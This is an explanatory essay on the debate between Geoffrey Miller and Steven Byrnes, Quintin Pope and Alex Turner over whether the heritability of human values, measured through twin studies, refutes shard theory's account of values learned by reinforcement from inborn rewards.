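# Does the heritability of human values refute learning theories of value? Geoffrey Miller's critique of shard theory and Steven Byrnes's reply

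## Before October 2022: heritability, reinforcement learning and shard theory

Shard theory is the hypothesis that people are born with some simple reward circuits and learn nearly everything else they care about. In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued, in *The heritability of human values*, that behavior genetics contradicts this, because differences in people's political, religious and moral values partly correlate with differences in their genes. Early in 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued, in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, that we should expect personalities and preferences to be heritable if people learn by reinforcement from reward circuits that differ from person to person.

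### What heritability measures

"Heritable" has a narrower meaning in genetics than in ordinary speech, and the dispute is hard to follow without it. Suppose we measure the height of everyone in a population. The variance, V_P, is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how much people's heights differ. Some part of that variance, V_G, is associated with genetic differences between them. The heritability of height in that population is V_G / V_P, a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* calls this the "broad" sense of the word; the "narrow" sense counts only the part of V_G that comes from adding up the separate effects of individual gene variants.

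In a later essay, *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes illustrates the ratio by imagining that everyone on Earth had the same DNA. Eye color would vary much less than it does now, height somewhat less, and native language just as much as before. So worldwide, heritability is high for eye color, medium for height, and zero for native language.

Genes build arms about as reliably as they build anything, yet the number of arms has low heritability. Nearly everyone has two, and most of the exceptions are presumably due to accidents, so giving everyone the same DNA would barely reduce the variation. Divorce is heritable, even though genes don't build an organ for it and how often people divorce depends a lot on what their culture thinks of marriage. This is probably because genes affect personality, looks and other things that influence whether a marriage lasts.

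So you can't infer how a trait comes about from its heritability. The sociologist Christopher Jencks gave an old example, which Byrnes takes from a book by the behavior geneticist Eric Turkheimer. Suppose a society despises red-haired children, so their mothers underfeed them and their schools discriminate against them. Many of them would grow up with low IQ scores, and the genes for red hair would look like genes for IQ. Those genes really would affect IQ in that society, but through other people's mistreatment, and the heritability figure would be the same as if they acted on neurons.

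A heritability estimate also applies only to a particular population at a particular time. If aliens killed half of all Americans at random, the heritability of lifespan in the United States would drop at once, with no change in anyone's genes, because the killings would add a lot of variation in lifespan unrelated to DNA.

### The twin method

Researchers can't assign people's genes experimentally, so they compare twins. Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins share essentially all their genes. Fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. The standard model splits the variance of a trait into three shares: A for additive genetic effects, C for the shared environment (non-genetic influences that make people raised in the same home alike) and E for the non-shared environment, which is everything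 left over.

If r is the correlation between twins, then rMZ = A + C, because identical twins have all their genes and their home in common, and rDZ = A/2 + C. Subtracting the fraternal correlation from the identical one leaves A/2. The rest is arithmetic:

- A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- C = 2rDZ − rMZ
- E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose scores on some personality test correlate at 0.50 between identical twins and at 0.25 between fraternal twins. Then A is 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, C is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and E is 0.50. These correlations are invented, but Byrnes reports that twin studies of adults in rich countries mostly find a similar split, with about half the variation attributed to genes, about half to non-shared environment and very little to anything else.

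A C of zero means only that growing up in the same home did not make these people more alike on the test. If a strict father made one daughter timid and the other rebellious, his influence would count toward E. E also includes luck, such as one twin making a friend who finds them a job, and measurement error, since people answer personality tests a bit differently depending on their mood.

The formulas hold only under some assumptions. Parents must not treat identical twins more alike just because they know them to be identical, couples must not resemble each other genetically more than strangers do, and genes must not work differently in different homes. The effects of genes must also simply add up, which Byrnes came to think is badly wrong for personality. (Douglas Falconer, whose name is attached to the formula for A, introduced it informally and then rejected it on the same ground, according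 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.)

The assumption about treatment doesn't require twins' environments to be equally similar in every way, though people often read it that way. In an example Byrnes made up, some genes make a child strong-willed, strong-willed children provoke their parents into strictness, and that strictness leaves them anxious as adults. Byrnes doesn't believe the last link, but if the chain were real, a twin study would correctly count all of it as genetic, because heritability by definition includes the effects of genes that work through a person's experiences. The heritability of values is therefore not by itself a problem for a theory on which people learn their values from experience, but the theory needs some route by which genetic differences could lead to different learning.

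### Rewards and what people learn from them

Reinforcement learning is a candidate for that route. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto define it as learning what to do so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. The learner isn't told which action is right and has to find out by trying different ones, and the reward may come well after the action that led to it.

A woman who has just started a job in a new city needs somewhere to have lunch. Her choice involves three things that people tend to confuse. The first is her reward function, the rule that turns tastes and sensations in her stomach into pleasure or disgust. She didn't choose it, and on Byrnes's account of the brain it is inborn. The second is the rewards she actually gets: a lot from the noodle shop on Tuesday, very little from the salad bar on Wednesday, and none from the excellent bakery around the corner, because she hasn't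 found it yet. The third is her value function, an estimate of what is worth doing that she gradually learns from these rewards. After a few weeks, turning left out of the office feels like a good idea, although the pavement itself isn't rewarding. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) likewise distinguish reward, which concerns what is good right now, from the value function, which concerns what is good in the long run.

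The estimate can be wrong, of course. She undervalues turning right, where the bakery is.

Two people with the same reward function can develop different eating habits because they work on different streets. Habits can also differ between two colleagues on the same street because one finds chili painful and the other loves it. Both colleagues learned where to eat, but an inborn difference in how they respond to chili explains why they learned different things.

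In "model-based" reinforcement learning, the learner also learns a model of how the world works, which it can use to think ahead. Without such a model, our office worker would walk to the noodle shop on a public holiday, find it shut, and lower her estimate a little. If her model includes the fact that shops close on holidays, she can decide to go somewhere else before she sets out. She can also look forward to a restaurant she has never visited, based on its menu. Byrnes thinks human beliefs, goals and preferences develop through model-based learning, and that both the world model and the value function start out random.

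### Learning from scratch

Byrnes had set out the neuroscience behind that view early in 2022, in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, part of a series of essays on brain-like AI. He says a system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the organism until it has learned something. An artificial neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. Byrnes proposed that the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum also fit it. He first estimated that these regions and some neighboring structures make up 96% of the brain's volume, and later lowered the figure to "more than 90%".

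The remainder is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which work from birth. In *Two subsystems*, the next essay in the series, Byrnes calls this part the Steering Subsystem, because it sends the learning part its rewards. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex run vaguely similar learning algorithms, he argues, but a human brainstem might give out reward for high social status and a squirrel's for burying nuts in the fall. (He admits that this is oversimplified.)

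Byrnes insists that learning from scratch is not a "blank slate" view, on which experience supplies most of what people want and believe. On his account, the learning rules are inborn, as are the large-scale wiring plan and the speed at which different regions learn at different ages. Learning from scratch can also produce things that anyone would call innate. For example, a bird whose brainstem could tell good song from bad, but had no instructions for singing, would learn every note of its species' song by trial and error, and the song would still be a product of its genes.

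Some of the evidence for Byrnes's assumption is suggestive. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion cells of a single type, called granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the exact connections of each. Genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in a comparable structure. But Byrnes also says that most of his confidence comes from how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is difficult for anyone else to check. One commenter on the essay raised a finding that seems to count against it: when researchers keep an animal's eyelids shut so that it has never seen anything, neurons in its visual cortex still respond selectively to lines at particular angles. Byrnes allows for learning before birth, possibly from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina, so the finding doesn't refute his view, but it does mean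 that useful structure in a newborn's cortex can't settle the question by itself.

By his own reckoning most evolutionary psychologists would reject the hypothesis. That is Miller's field.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, published the main statement of shard theory in September 2022. Byrnes remarked in a comment on Miller's essay that the shard theory discussions drew significantly on his own work on learning from scratch. He was therefore partly defending his own premises when he defended within-lifetime learning a few months after the theory was published.

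A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), uses a baby to illustrate how one forms. The baby's cortex and movements are random at first. Eventually a lollipop lands on the baby's tongue, and the sugar triggers an inborn reward circuit. The circuit cannot recognize lollipops. It crudely strengthens whatever the cortex was computing just before, including something like "when there is a bright red disk in the middle of view, reach for it". The next time a red disk appears, that computation is more likely to run, and if it leads to sugar again, it grows stronger still. If crying happens to bring the disk within reach, the tendency to cry in that situation also grows stronger and becomes linked to the tendency to reach.

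Adults have many such shards, much more sophisticated ones, and these conflict with one another. Udell describes someone who turns down the most prestigious law school that admitted them for fear of feeding an egotistical streak they dislike in themselves. He thinks their other shards are keeping the egotistical one from getting the rewards that would strengthen it. He admits the theory has trouble explaining some things, such as why people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, when a crude inborn reward circuit shouldn't be able to improve like that. He thinks such puzzles might falsify the theory.

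Pope and Turner based shard theory on three assumptions. Assumption 1 is that the "cortex is basically (locally) randomly initialized." Assumption 2 is that the brain does self-supervised learning: it constantly predicts what it will experience next and corrects itself when it is wrong. Assumption 3 is that the brain does reinforcement learning, with a genetically specified reward system.

The word in parentheses limits Assumption 1 to the wiring within each region of the cortex. Pope and Turner meant that this fine, cell-by-cell wiring starts out mostly random, so a region's content has to come from learning. Genes may well determine which regions connect to which, and Pope and Turner did not deny it, so evidence that genes shape the brain's large-scale layout is compatible with their assumption.

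### Why genes can't point to "death"

Two months earlier, Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022) had argued for its title claim from the same premise. Turner starts with an engineer who wants to build an AI that cares about trees. The AI will learn some concept of a tree during training, but nobody can say beforehand which parts of the network will hold that concept or how they will encode it. So the engineer can't write code in advance that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it for more.

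Turner argues that evolution had the engineer's problem. People learn the concept of death in childhood and store it somewhere in the cortex. If the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, nobody can predict which neurons will end up representing death. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. A genetically built circuit that made people afraid whenever they thought about death would have to connect to the exact neurons that represent it, but the genetic instructions were complete before any neuron had taken on that role. So genes can't specify such a circuit, and the fear of death must come about in some other way. The same applies to a circuit that detects thoughts about cheating on a partner, or one that notices that somebody has higher status.

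Genes can make use of the senses because nerve cells in the eye sit in predictable places. Turner accepts that an inborn detector for cute faces could take input from the retina and trigger reward. He thinks genes supply fairly simple machinery of this kind, plus the learning algorithms, and that values develop from the two together.

Turner saw people blind from birth as evidence against one way around the problem. Everyone's brain might learn edges, then shapes, then people, and store each in roughly the same place relative to the last, so that a circuit connected to the usual place could detect the concept of a person. But the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently. Such a circuit would connect to the wrong place, and blind people would lose whatever part of caring about others depends on it, which Turner assumed they don't. He didn't treat this as proof. He put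 the chance that genes do access several interesting mental events at 4%, then at 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and at 3% by the end of August.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, which much older circuits control. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon can set off bodily fear. If so, a learned concept may already be tied to an inborn reaction, without the genes having to specify where the concept is in the brain. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen but knew of no evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. The objection doesn't refute his point about direct wiring, but it makes "inaccessible" seem too strong.

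Turner's argument rules out only circuits that genes specify directly. He granted from the start that genes indirectly help to specify the whole adult brain, much as a programmer shapes a trained network by choosing the training method and the data. The argument does not address whether people with different genes learn different values, a question on which Miller could cite many studies. Miller also thought the same reasoning would stop genes from building a spine or a retina.

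## October 2022: Miller's critique and the answers of shard theory's authors

Miller published his essay on 20 October 2022, less than seven weeks after Pope and Turner's main statement of shard theory. He didn't number the steps of his argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. On shard theory, people inherit only a few crude reward circuits, presumably the same in everyone, and learn all their other values.
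2. So if two adults have different values, the difference must come from their families, their culture and their other experiences.
3. But values differ between people partly because of genetic differences, and growing up in the same home does little to make people's values alike.
4. So shard theory is wrong about where values come from, and Assumption 1, on which most of the brain's circuits start out random and have to be learned, is false.

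Miller called this a "relatively" blank slate theory. He pointed out that no credible blank slate theory was ever entirely blank, since even the strictest behaviorists of the last century accepted that sugar is rewarding from birth. He was moderately confident that some key assumptions of shard theory clash with behavior genetics. But he had very low confidence about whether the theory could be repaired, and imagined that a "Shard Theory 2.0" might still be useful. He also wasn't sure that Assumption 1 was as fundamental as Pope and Turner had made it seem.

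Miller acknowledged that behavior genetics has always been about variation in traits and not about how traits develop, which makes his conclusion harder to reach. A month earlier, Fuentes and Bird (2022) had made a harsher version of the point in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes*, denying that heritability measures nature's contribution relative to nurture's. Assumption 1 is about how the brain develops, so Miller had to connect it to the figures on variation. He did so through the idea that everyone has the same inborn rewards.

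### How heritable are values?

Miller's broadest evidence was a meta-analysis of nearly every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, by Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, combined results on 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications. It covered about 2.2 million different twin pairs, or 14.6 million if a pair is counted again for each trait that a study measured. The average heritability was 0.49, as Miller reported. He added that the shared environment typically had negligible effects, but the size of those effects depends on how one calculates them. Applying the twin formulas to the average correlations gives 0.04 for the shared environment, while the average of the published estimates is 0.17.

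Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap to how twin researchers choose which effects to estimate. Researchers can't estimate both a shared-environment effect and a non-additive genetic effect (one that depends on combinations of genes) from twin correlations alone, so they pick whichever seems to fit the data better. If they pick the genetic effect, they set the shared environment to zero. Their estimates of the shared environment can therefore be too high but never below zero, which raises the average. *Missing compared to what?* notes that the two methods give 0.10 and 0.18 for cognitive traits.

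For an argument about values, the heritability of values matters more than the average across all traits. Miller didn't single out the meta-analysis's "social values" category, which was among the least heritable of the 28 categories. Bioscience Technology's *In-Depth Look at History’s Largest Genetic Twin Study* (2015) gave its heritability as 30%, compared with 68% for bipolar disorder.

| | All traits | Social values |
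|---|---|---|
| Correlation between identical twins | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Correlation between fraternal twins | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Heritability, from the formulas | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Shared environment, from the formulas | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Heritability, average of published estimates | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Shared environment, average of published estimates | 0.17 | 0.27 |

On these numbers, the home people grow up in affects their social values about as much as their genes do, and possibly more. The formulas give the shared environment an even larger share here than the published estimates do, so the researchers' habit of setting effects to zero can't explain this result. Polderman and colleagues also report that twin correlations suggest the shared environment substantially affects religion and spirituality.

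The table's estimates are uncertain. The fraternal correlation for social values comes from only 45 results and has a standard error of 0.06, so the heritability from the formulas could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.4. Couples also tend to share values, as a commenter on Miller's essay observed. This can make fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formulas assume. If so, some of the apparent influence of the home is genetic.

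Other evidence is kinder to Miller. He cited a 2021 review that put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and a meta-analysis of 134 studies that found about the same for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), which reviewed all the published twin studies of human values, found that identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did for most values and in most studies. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and effects of the shared environment were generally weaker. (Leaving out the estimates that weren't significant makes that range look higher than it should.)

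Miller also said that studies of measured DNA supported the same conclusion. When the same commenter asked for examples, he listed genome-wide association studies of risk tolerance, impatience, antisocial behavior, cannabis use and sexual orientation. These studies search people's DNA for variants associated with a trait. Miller agreed that there weren't yet good ones on political, religious or moral values, for which he was relying mostly on studies of twins and other relatives.

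None of this makes the heritability of values zero, and Miller needed only some genetic influence on them. His claim that upbringing matters little is weaker, at least for religion. He also counted whatever children in the same household *and culture* have in common as shared environment, which the commenter said was a mistake. Twin studies almost always take place within one culture. Suppose every family in a country teaches its children that eating dogs is disgusting, and all the children come to believe it. The lesson would completely determine how they feel about eating dogs, but it would explain none of the differences between them, because there wouldn't be any. A twin study in that country could find a shared-environment effect of zero for food preferences in general, but we still wouldn't know how much people's tastes depend on their culture.

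### Do people have the same rewards?

Pope accepted most of Miller's figures. He said he hadn't studied behavior genetics much, but his rough guess for any trait, values included, was that genes explain about half the variance. He didn't think shard theory strongly predicted any particular level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism. He saw it as a theory of how genes influence values.

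Pope rejected the idea that everyone has the same rewards, asking why reward circuitry, or the values it gives rise to, would be constant across people. He gave the example of domesticated foxes. Breeders could select for tameness only because foxes already differed genetically, and Pope thought the differences probably included their reward circuits. Turner likewise saw no reason why reward circuitry couldn't differ between the sexes or become more or less active over a lifetime.

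If rewards differ between people for genetic reasons, the heritability of values no longer shows that Assumption 1 is false. Two people could both learn their values from scratch and end up with different ones, like the colleagues who disagree about chili. But this reply makes the theory compatible with almost any heritability figure, so the figures can't support it either.

Miller's own descriptions of the evidence fit well with Pope's proposal that differences in reward are heritable. He wrote that extraverts find social interaction more rewarding, and that addictions reflect how rewarding a drug is to a particular brain. A 2019 meta-analysis of 476 estimates, covering 11 kinds of behavior in many animal species, found an average heritability of 0.24, and Miller again interpreted the behavior in terms of reward. He took "aggression" to mean how rewarding it is to attack others and "boldness"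 to mean how rewarding it is to investigate predators.

It's easier to see how this would work for sweets than for religion. In June 2023, Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Pope how a circuit that responds to glucose or smiles could make one twin's churchgoing resemble the other's. Pope agreed that this was one of the harder cases. He suggested that genes might make awe more rewarding for some people, who might then be drawn to religion. Filan objected that if people learn awe, it could sit in a different place in each brain, where no inborn circuit would detect it. Pope replied that a circuit could respond to a pattern of activity across the brain without relying on an exact location, much as researchers can guess people's emotions from electrical recordings on the scalp somewhat better than chance. Pope offered this possible mechanism as speculation.

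Miller also took shard theory to imply that genes have most of their effect before birth and experience takes over afterwards, so that heritability should fall as people grow up. He argued that the heritability of intelligence instead rises, citing a 2014 review that put it at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. He added that many heritable values don't show until later in life, when people vote, invest money or raise children.

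Pope "completely" disagreed with the implication, because the reward system keeps working throughout life. He pointed out that an AI trained by reinforcement learning acts randomly at first, and that its reward function influences its behavior more and more as training goes on. Byrnes, who also replied to the essay, expected heritability to rise for a similar reason, which he developed the following year. He added that the inborn reward function itself changes as the body develops, as when sex drive increases at puberty. So the figures on intelligence don't count against learning from reward. They also aren't typical of all traits, since heritability estimates across all the traits in the 2015 meta-analysis fell somewhat after adolescence.

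### Genes and the cortex

Miller's most direct argument against Assumption 1 used brain imaging. Studies based on the Human Connectome Project, which maps the brain's wiring with scanners, had found that genes influence the connections between regions throughout the cortex, not only in the older structures underneath it. In one study, genes influenced the connections among 39 cortical regions more than the shared environment did. Researchers had also found that genes influence how much myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibers, different parts of the cortex have. Miller thought the myelin findings directly contradicted the assumption.

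The disagreement was largely about the word "locally", since neither Byrnes nor shard theory's authors denied that genes shape the cortex's large-scale layout. Byrnes compared the cortex to a convolutional neural network, a kind of AI often used to recognize images. Before training, such a network already has a lot of structure. Its tenth layer passes signals to the eleventh and not to the twenty-seventh, and its design treats neighboring pixels differently from distant ones. But the strengths of its connections are random, so it still has to learn from scratch.

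Pope went a bit further and allowed for genetic influence on the local wiring too. Engineers have several methods for choosing a network's random starting values, which all count as random but produce different local structures. Pope expected the brain's method to vary between regions and between people. Turner claimed that genes don't hard-code the content of a skill, such as how to recognize a dog or how bold to be when flirting. He saw no conflict between this claim and genes influencing which areas get myelin.

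This seems a good answer to the imaging studies. Scanners show regions and thick bundles of fibers, while Assumption 1 is about the much finer connections between individual cells. Even a heritable pattern in an adult's cortex may not have been there before learning, since genes could have led that person to use their brain differently. But Byrnes conceded that the inborn layout biases particular parts of the cortex toward learning particular types of patterns. If that bias were so strong that a region could hardly learn anything else, the region would be almost the same as an inborn circuit.

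Pope also argued from the size of the genome, as Byrnes had done for the cerebellum. The genome has only about 3 billion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), so Pope concluded that most of the brain's content must come from learning. Turner thought his co-author's inference was invalid. A short program can produce much more data than it contains if the data follow a pattern. The genome is too small to contain an arbitrary wiring diagram for the whole brain, but Miller said that nobody believed it contained one.

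Turner partly agreed with Miller about how much shard theory depended on Assumption 1. He didn't consider the assumption essential to the theory's analysis of how rewards shape behavior. But if it were false, he would give that analysis less weight and start to wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found.

### The exchange on fear of death

Turner had argued that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death, because they can't specify in advance which neurons will represent death. Miller thought this got evolution backwards. A genetic variant produces a slightly different animal, and if that animal leaves more offspring, the variant spreads, without genes ever having to "scan" a finished brain and copy its design.

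A commenter replied that Miller had answered a question about evolution when Turner's question was about development. Evolution can favor people who avoid dying, but that doesn't explain what the favored genes do while a brain is growing. For the blink reflex, they seem to contain a recipe for a particular circuit in the brainstem, and babies can blink from birth. Babies don't fear death in the abstract or want dollar bills, so if genes contribute to such motives, the recipe must involve a lot of interaction with the world. Pope compared his and Turner's reasoning to using chemistry to work out what can happen inside a cell. The limits that chemistry sets help to show how cells work, and nobody takes them as evidence that cells don't work.

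Miller still wasn't persuaded. He said that scientists can't trace how genes build a finger either, since thousands of them interact to do it, and that our difficulty in imagining how genes could code for a fear of death is no evidence that they can't. He added that some animals' bodies encode such a fear in a practical sense. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads.

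Turner did not dispute the spider example. He agreed that evolution had made people afraid in many situations where death is likely, and denied only that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death. He used a hypothetical example to explain why the existence of well-adapted animals doesn't settle this. He imagined frogs that learn as adults that a certain undercurrent is deadly, though they can't see or feel anything that directly distinguishes it. Evolution might be unable to make frogs fear that undercurrent, because no inborn circuit could identify it. A biologist would see that the frogs were well adapted in many other ways and wouldn't notice that this fear was missing.

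The frog example is a fair reply to Miller's examples, which all involve things an animal can sense. It doesn't show that genes are unable to access learned concepts, and Pope later described a case where they seem to do so indirectly. In an experiment he discussed on AXRP, researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats hated. The researchers then injected the rats with a substance that induced a state like severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although it had given them only unpleasant experiences. Pope's explanation, which he took from Byrnes, is that rats have an inborn system for predicting the taste of salt. This system learns to respond to whatever predicts salt, including a laboratory sprayer. Genes can then make the prediction attractive when the body needs salt, without specifying anything about sprayers.

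Genes can use the taste of salt as a starting point, but the abstract idea of death has no taste. Still, Turner's later change of view gives some support to Miller's complaint about imagination. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner's last estimate of the chance that genes access several interesting mental events had been 3%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a new way of training AI systems that steers what they learn about a chosen subject into a chosen part of the network. He didn't know whether genes do anything similar in the cortex, but he now thought it possible.

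### Mechanistic and functional blank slates

After reading the replies, Miller divided his blank-slate charge in two. A theory is a *mechanistic* blank slate if it gives genes little direct control over how the brain gets its content. He thought this was only partly true of shard theory, since it includes inborn rewards. A theory is a *functional* blank slate if it makes no use of what a behavior evolved to do, and he thought this applied to shard theory even more.

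Evolutionary psychologists usually start by asking what problem a behavior solved for our ancestors and how its details help to solve it, and they may get quite far without knowing which neurons are involved. Miller worried that calling something "learned" tends to stop people from asking these questions. He thought, for example, that assuming people simply learn to be jealous had hidden differences between men and women, and between jealousy over sex and jealousy over a partner's affection and resources. He also questioned what the word "learned" adds. Lungs grow properly only in air with the right gases, but nobody says that they learn their structure from the atmosphere. Brains may likewise rely on things that every generation of children encounters, such as gravity or relatives, to build what evolution selected for.

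Pope and Turner's points about random wiring and hidden concepts don't answer this complaint, because they concern mechanism. Turner granted that evolution had selected genes that tend to produce minds that care more about their own group. But Udell's baby starts with a taste for sugar, which alone won't make anyone loyal or jealous. Anyone who argues that people learn their values from inborn rewards has to say which rewards those are, and Miller's field has spent decades studying what they might be for.

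## Early 2023: Byrnes's reply

Byrnes couldn't identify the inborn rewards behind most human values either, but he thought he could explain why values are heritable without knowing them. He gave the explanation three times: in a comment under Miller's essay in October 2022, in a comment on someone else's debate in January 2023, and in a short post published soon afterwards, *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*.

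### The two earlier versions

In his comment under *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes imagined a woman called Alice whose inborn reward function disposes her to like authoritarian ideas. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears an argument for authoritarianism, so she doesn't grow up authoritarian. By adulthood she has read a lot, met many people and lived in several places. She has come across the arguments, and they appeal to her. Another person with a similar reward function would probably reach similar views by a different route. Coming across such ideas takes time, so Byrnes wasn't surprised that heritability rises with age. He admitted that he didn't know what kind of reward function could make anyone lean toward authoritarianism.

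He also thought Pope and Turner used "values" to mean what he would call "desires". Byrnes likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbor Dani, and he could list 5,000 more things he likes. Nobody thinks there is a gene for each. Genes that affect taste help explain why he likes the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty help explain why he likes the river, though a first kiss there would have made him like it a bit more. He guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of informal computer code, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. He therefore wouldn't have called the circuitry "crude", as Pope and Turner did, and was closer to Miller than they were on this point.

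The January comment was about an exchange between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Alexander had described how a child might acquire a conscience. In his account, the child steals, the parents punish it, and it learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught". In most people, he suggested, the real aversion to stealing eventually grows into a sense of ethics. Yudkowsky replied, half-jokingly, that the Soviets had believed in this sort of psychology and had failed when they tried to build New Soviet Humans with it.

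Byrnes thought Yudkowsky had conflated two ideas. One is that people learn by reinforcement during their lives, which Byrnes considers true and important. The other is that parents or other authorities decide the reward function, which Byrnes called preposterous. Parents do influence the rewards a child gets, but so does everything else in the world, and the parents' influence can even have the opposite effect from the one they intended, which is why reverse psychology can work.

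Yudkowsky also cited an experiment in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They do badly when the rule is that a card with an even number on one side must be red on the other, but much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby took this as evidence that people have an inborn ability to detect cheating. Byrnes suspected that people just reason better about rules that already make sense to them, and predicted that they would do as well with a rule against touching a hot stove. Another commenter tried this on one of OpenAI's language models, which failed the standard puzzle ten times out of ten and solved a stove version nine times out of ten. People may solve the puzzle differently, but the result shows that learning can produce the pattern without an evolved cheating detector. Byrnes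 still thought people might have an inborn way of detecting cheats, and expected that it would work through the reward function.

A reader then pointed out that parents have a lot of control over a child's rewards, even if they have little control over the child's reward function. Byrnes agreed that his comment had been sloppy, and said that he had never read the original behaviorists and might have a caricature of them in mind. His second attempt contained most of what went into the post.

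### From reinforcement learning to behaviorism

Byrnes doesn't name Miller in the post. He says only that someone once politely told him his view of learning was obviously false because personality is heritable. But on 3 February 2023, he linked to the post under Miller's essay.

Byrnes firmly believes that genes predict a lot about someone's personality and that upbringing makes little difference to it, leaving aside cases such as flagrant abuse and neglect. He also firmly believes that people learn what they want from scratch, by reinforcement. He argues that this second belief "naturally implies" the first. He thinks they seem to conflict because people associate heritability with evolutionary psychology and reinforcement with behaviorism, B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, and the two schools have long been opposed.

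Byrnes rejects the assumptions that parents control what a child finds rewarding and that the child stops learning after growing up. Reinforcement learning would make parents responsible for their children's adult personalities only if both were true.

Byrnes starts with two accounts of what happens after childhood. In what he calls the continuous learning story, people keep settling into whatever ways of thinking and behaving suit their reward function in their current surroundings. A girl learns what feels good around her parents and around her friends, and later what feels good as an adult with a job. In the learn-then-get-stuck story, she learns her patterns in childhood and keeps them for life. Byrnes thinks that even patterns that could get stuck usually don't, because a long life involves a lot of "shaking the jar". People move, change jobs and fall in love, and so try many ways of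 living at least briefly. Some discover one that suits them and that their childhood had hidden or made unattractive.

Byrnes offers three pieces of evidence for continuous learning, of unequal strength. One is that cultures change within a lifetime. He writes that almost everyone in the United States used to oppose gay marriage and now almost nobody does. That is an exaggeration, and some of the change came from older generations dying, which would shift opinion even if individuals never changed their views. But many adults did change their minds. Another is that people can have quite different personalities with family and with friends. This shows that behavior depends on company, but an adult who returns to a childhood role around family may never have lost the childhood pattern.

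His remaining evidence is heritability itself. As he remembers the research, parenting has some effect on what children believe and do, but the effect fades once they grow up. This is a good reason to believe that learning continues. But if we believe it for this reason, we can't also say that the theory predicted the heritability of adult personality. Byrnes has shown that continued learning is compatible with heritability, which is enough to answer Miller but is a weaker claim than "naturally implies".

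He allows for exceptions, since childhood accents persist and childhood phobias sometimes do. In 2025 he suggested that accents persist because some part of the cortex almost stops learning after childhood. (The person he was talking to had moved from Australia to the United States at 25, and said that ten years later few people could guess where they came from.) He suggested that phobias persist because the reward itself has changed. Someone terrified of dogs has an awful time near them, so continuing to learn from reward doesn't help. Ordinary motivation seems different to him. If something you did throughout childhood makes you miserable today and again tomorrow, you probably won't try it a third time. Adults who become depressed lose interest even in things they have loved since childhood.

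### How much can parents reward?

Byrnes argues that even in childhood, people learn what feels good in their parents' presence, which may be quite different from what their parents want them to learn. He gives the example of a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding and whose parents try to discourage defiance with praise. The inborn reward comes exactly when the child has the defiant thought, always feels good, and might come 3,000 times a day, while the praise might come a few times a day. The parents can't see what the child is thinking, so they may praise the child just after some misdeed they haven't noticed. The child may not enjoy the praise, and may even dislike it.

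Byrnes made up these numbers as an illustration, and he again leaves open how an inborn circuit could reward defiance. The comparison would also look different for a child who loves praise. Parents also influence children by choosing the neighborhood, the school and, to some extent, the friends. Still, Miller had suggested something similar in his answer to Byrnes's October comment. He wrote that much of our reward circuitry is probably hard for other people to manipulate, because they would exploit any way to change what we really want.

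### An invented example

As a numerical example, suppose we measure how much time people spend with others. Let g be a person's inborn taste for company, p the pressure their parents put on them to be sociable, and e everything else, including luck. The three are unrelated, and children in the same family get the same p. The variances of g and p are each 1, and the variance of e is 0.5.

While children live at home, their behavior is 0.5g + 0.5p + e. Each part's contribution to the variance is its coefficient squared times its own variance, so taste adds 0.25, pressure adds 0.25 and luck adds 0.5. These sum to 1, so heritability is 25% and the shared environment also accounts for 25%.

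The children then grow up, leave home and keep learning until their behavior equals g + e. Taste adds 1 to the variance and luck adds 0.5, so heritability is 1/1.5, or 67%, and the shared environment accounts for 0%. Nobody's genes have changed, and the parents' pressure did affect the children while it lasted. If the childhood patterns had persisted, both figures would have stayed at 25%.

| | Behavior | Heritability | Shared environment |
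|---|---|---|---|
| Children at home | 0.5g + 0.5p + e | 25% | 25% |
| Adults who keep learning | g + e | 67% | 0% |
| Adults stuck in their childhood patterns | 0.5g + 0.5p + e | 25% | 25% |
| Stuck adults whose parents never had any leverage | 0.5g + e | 33% | 0% |
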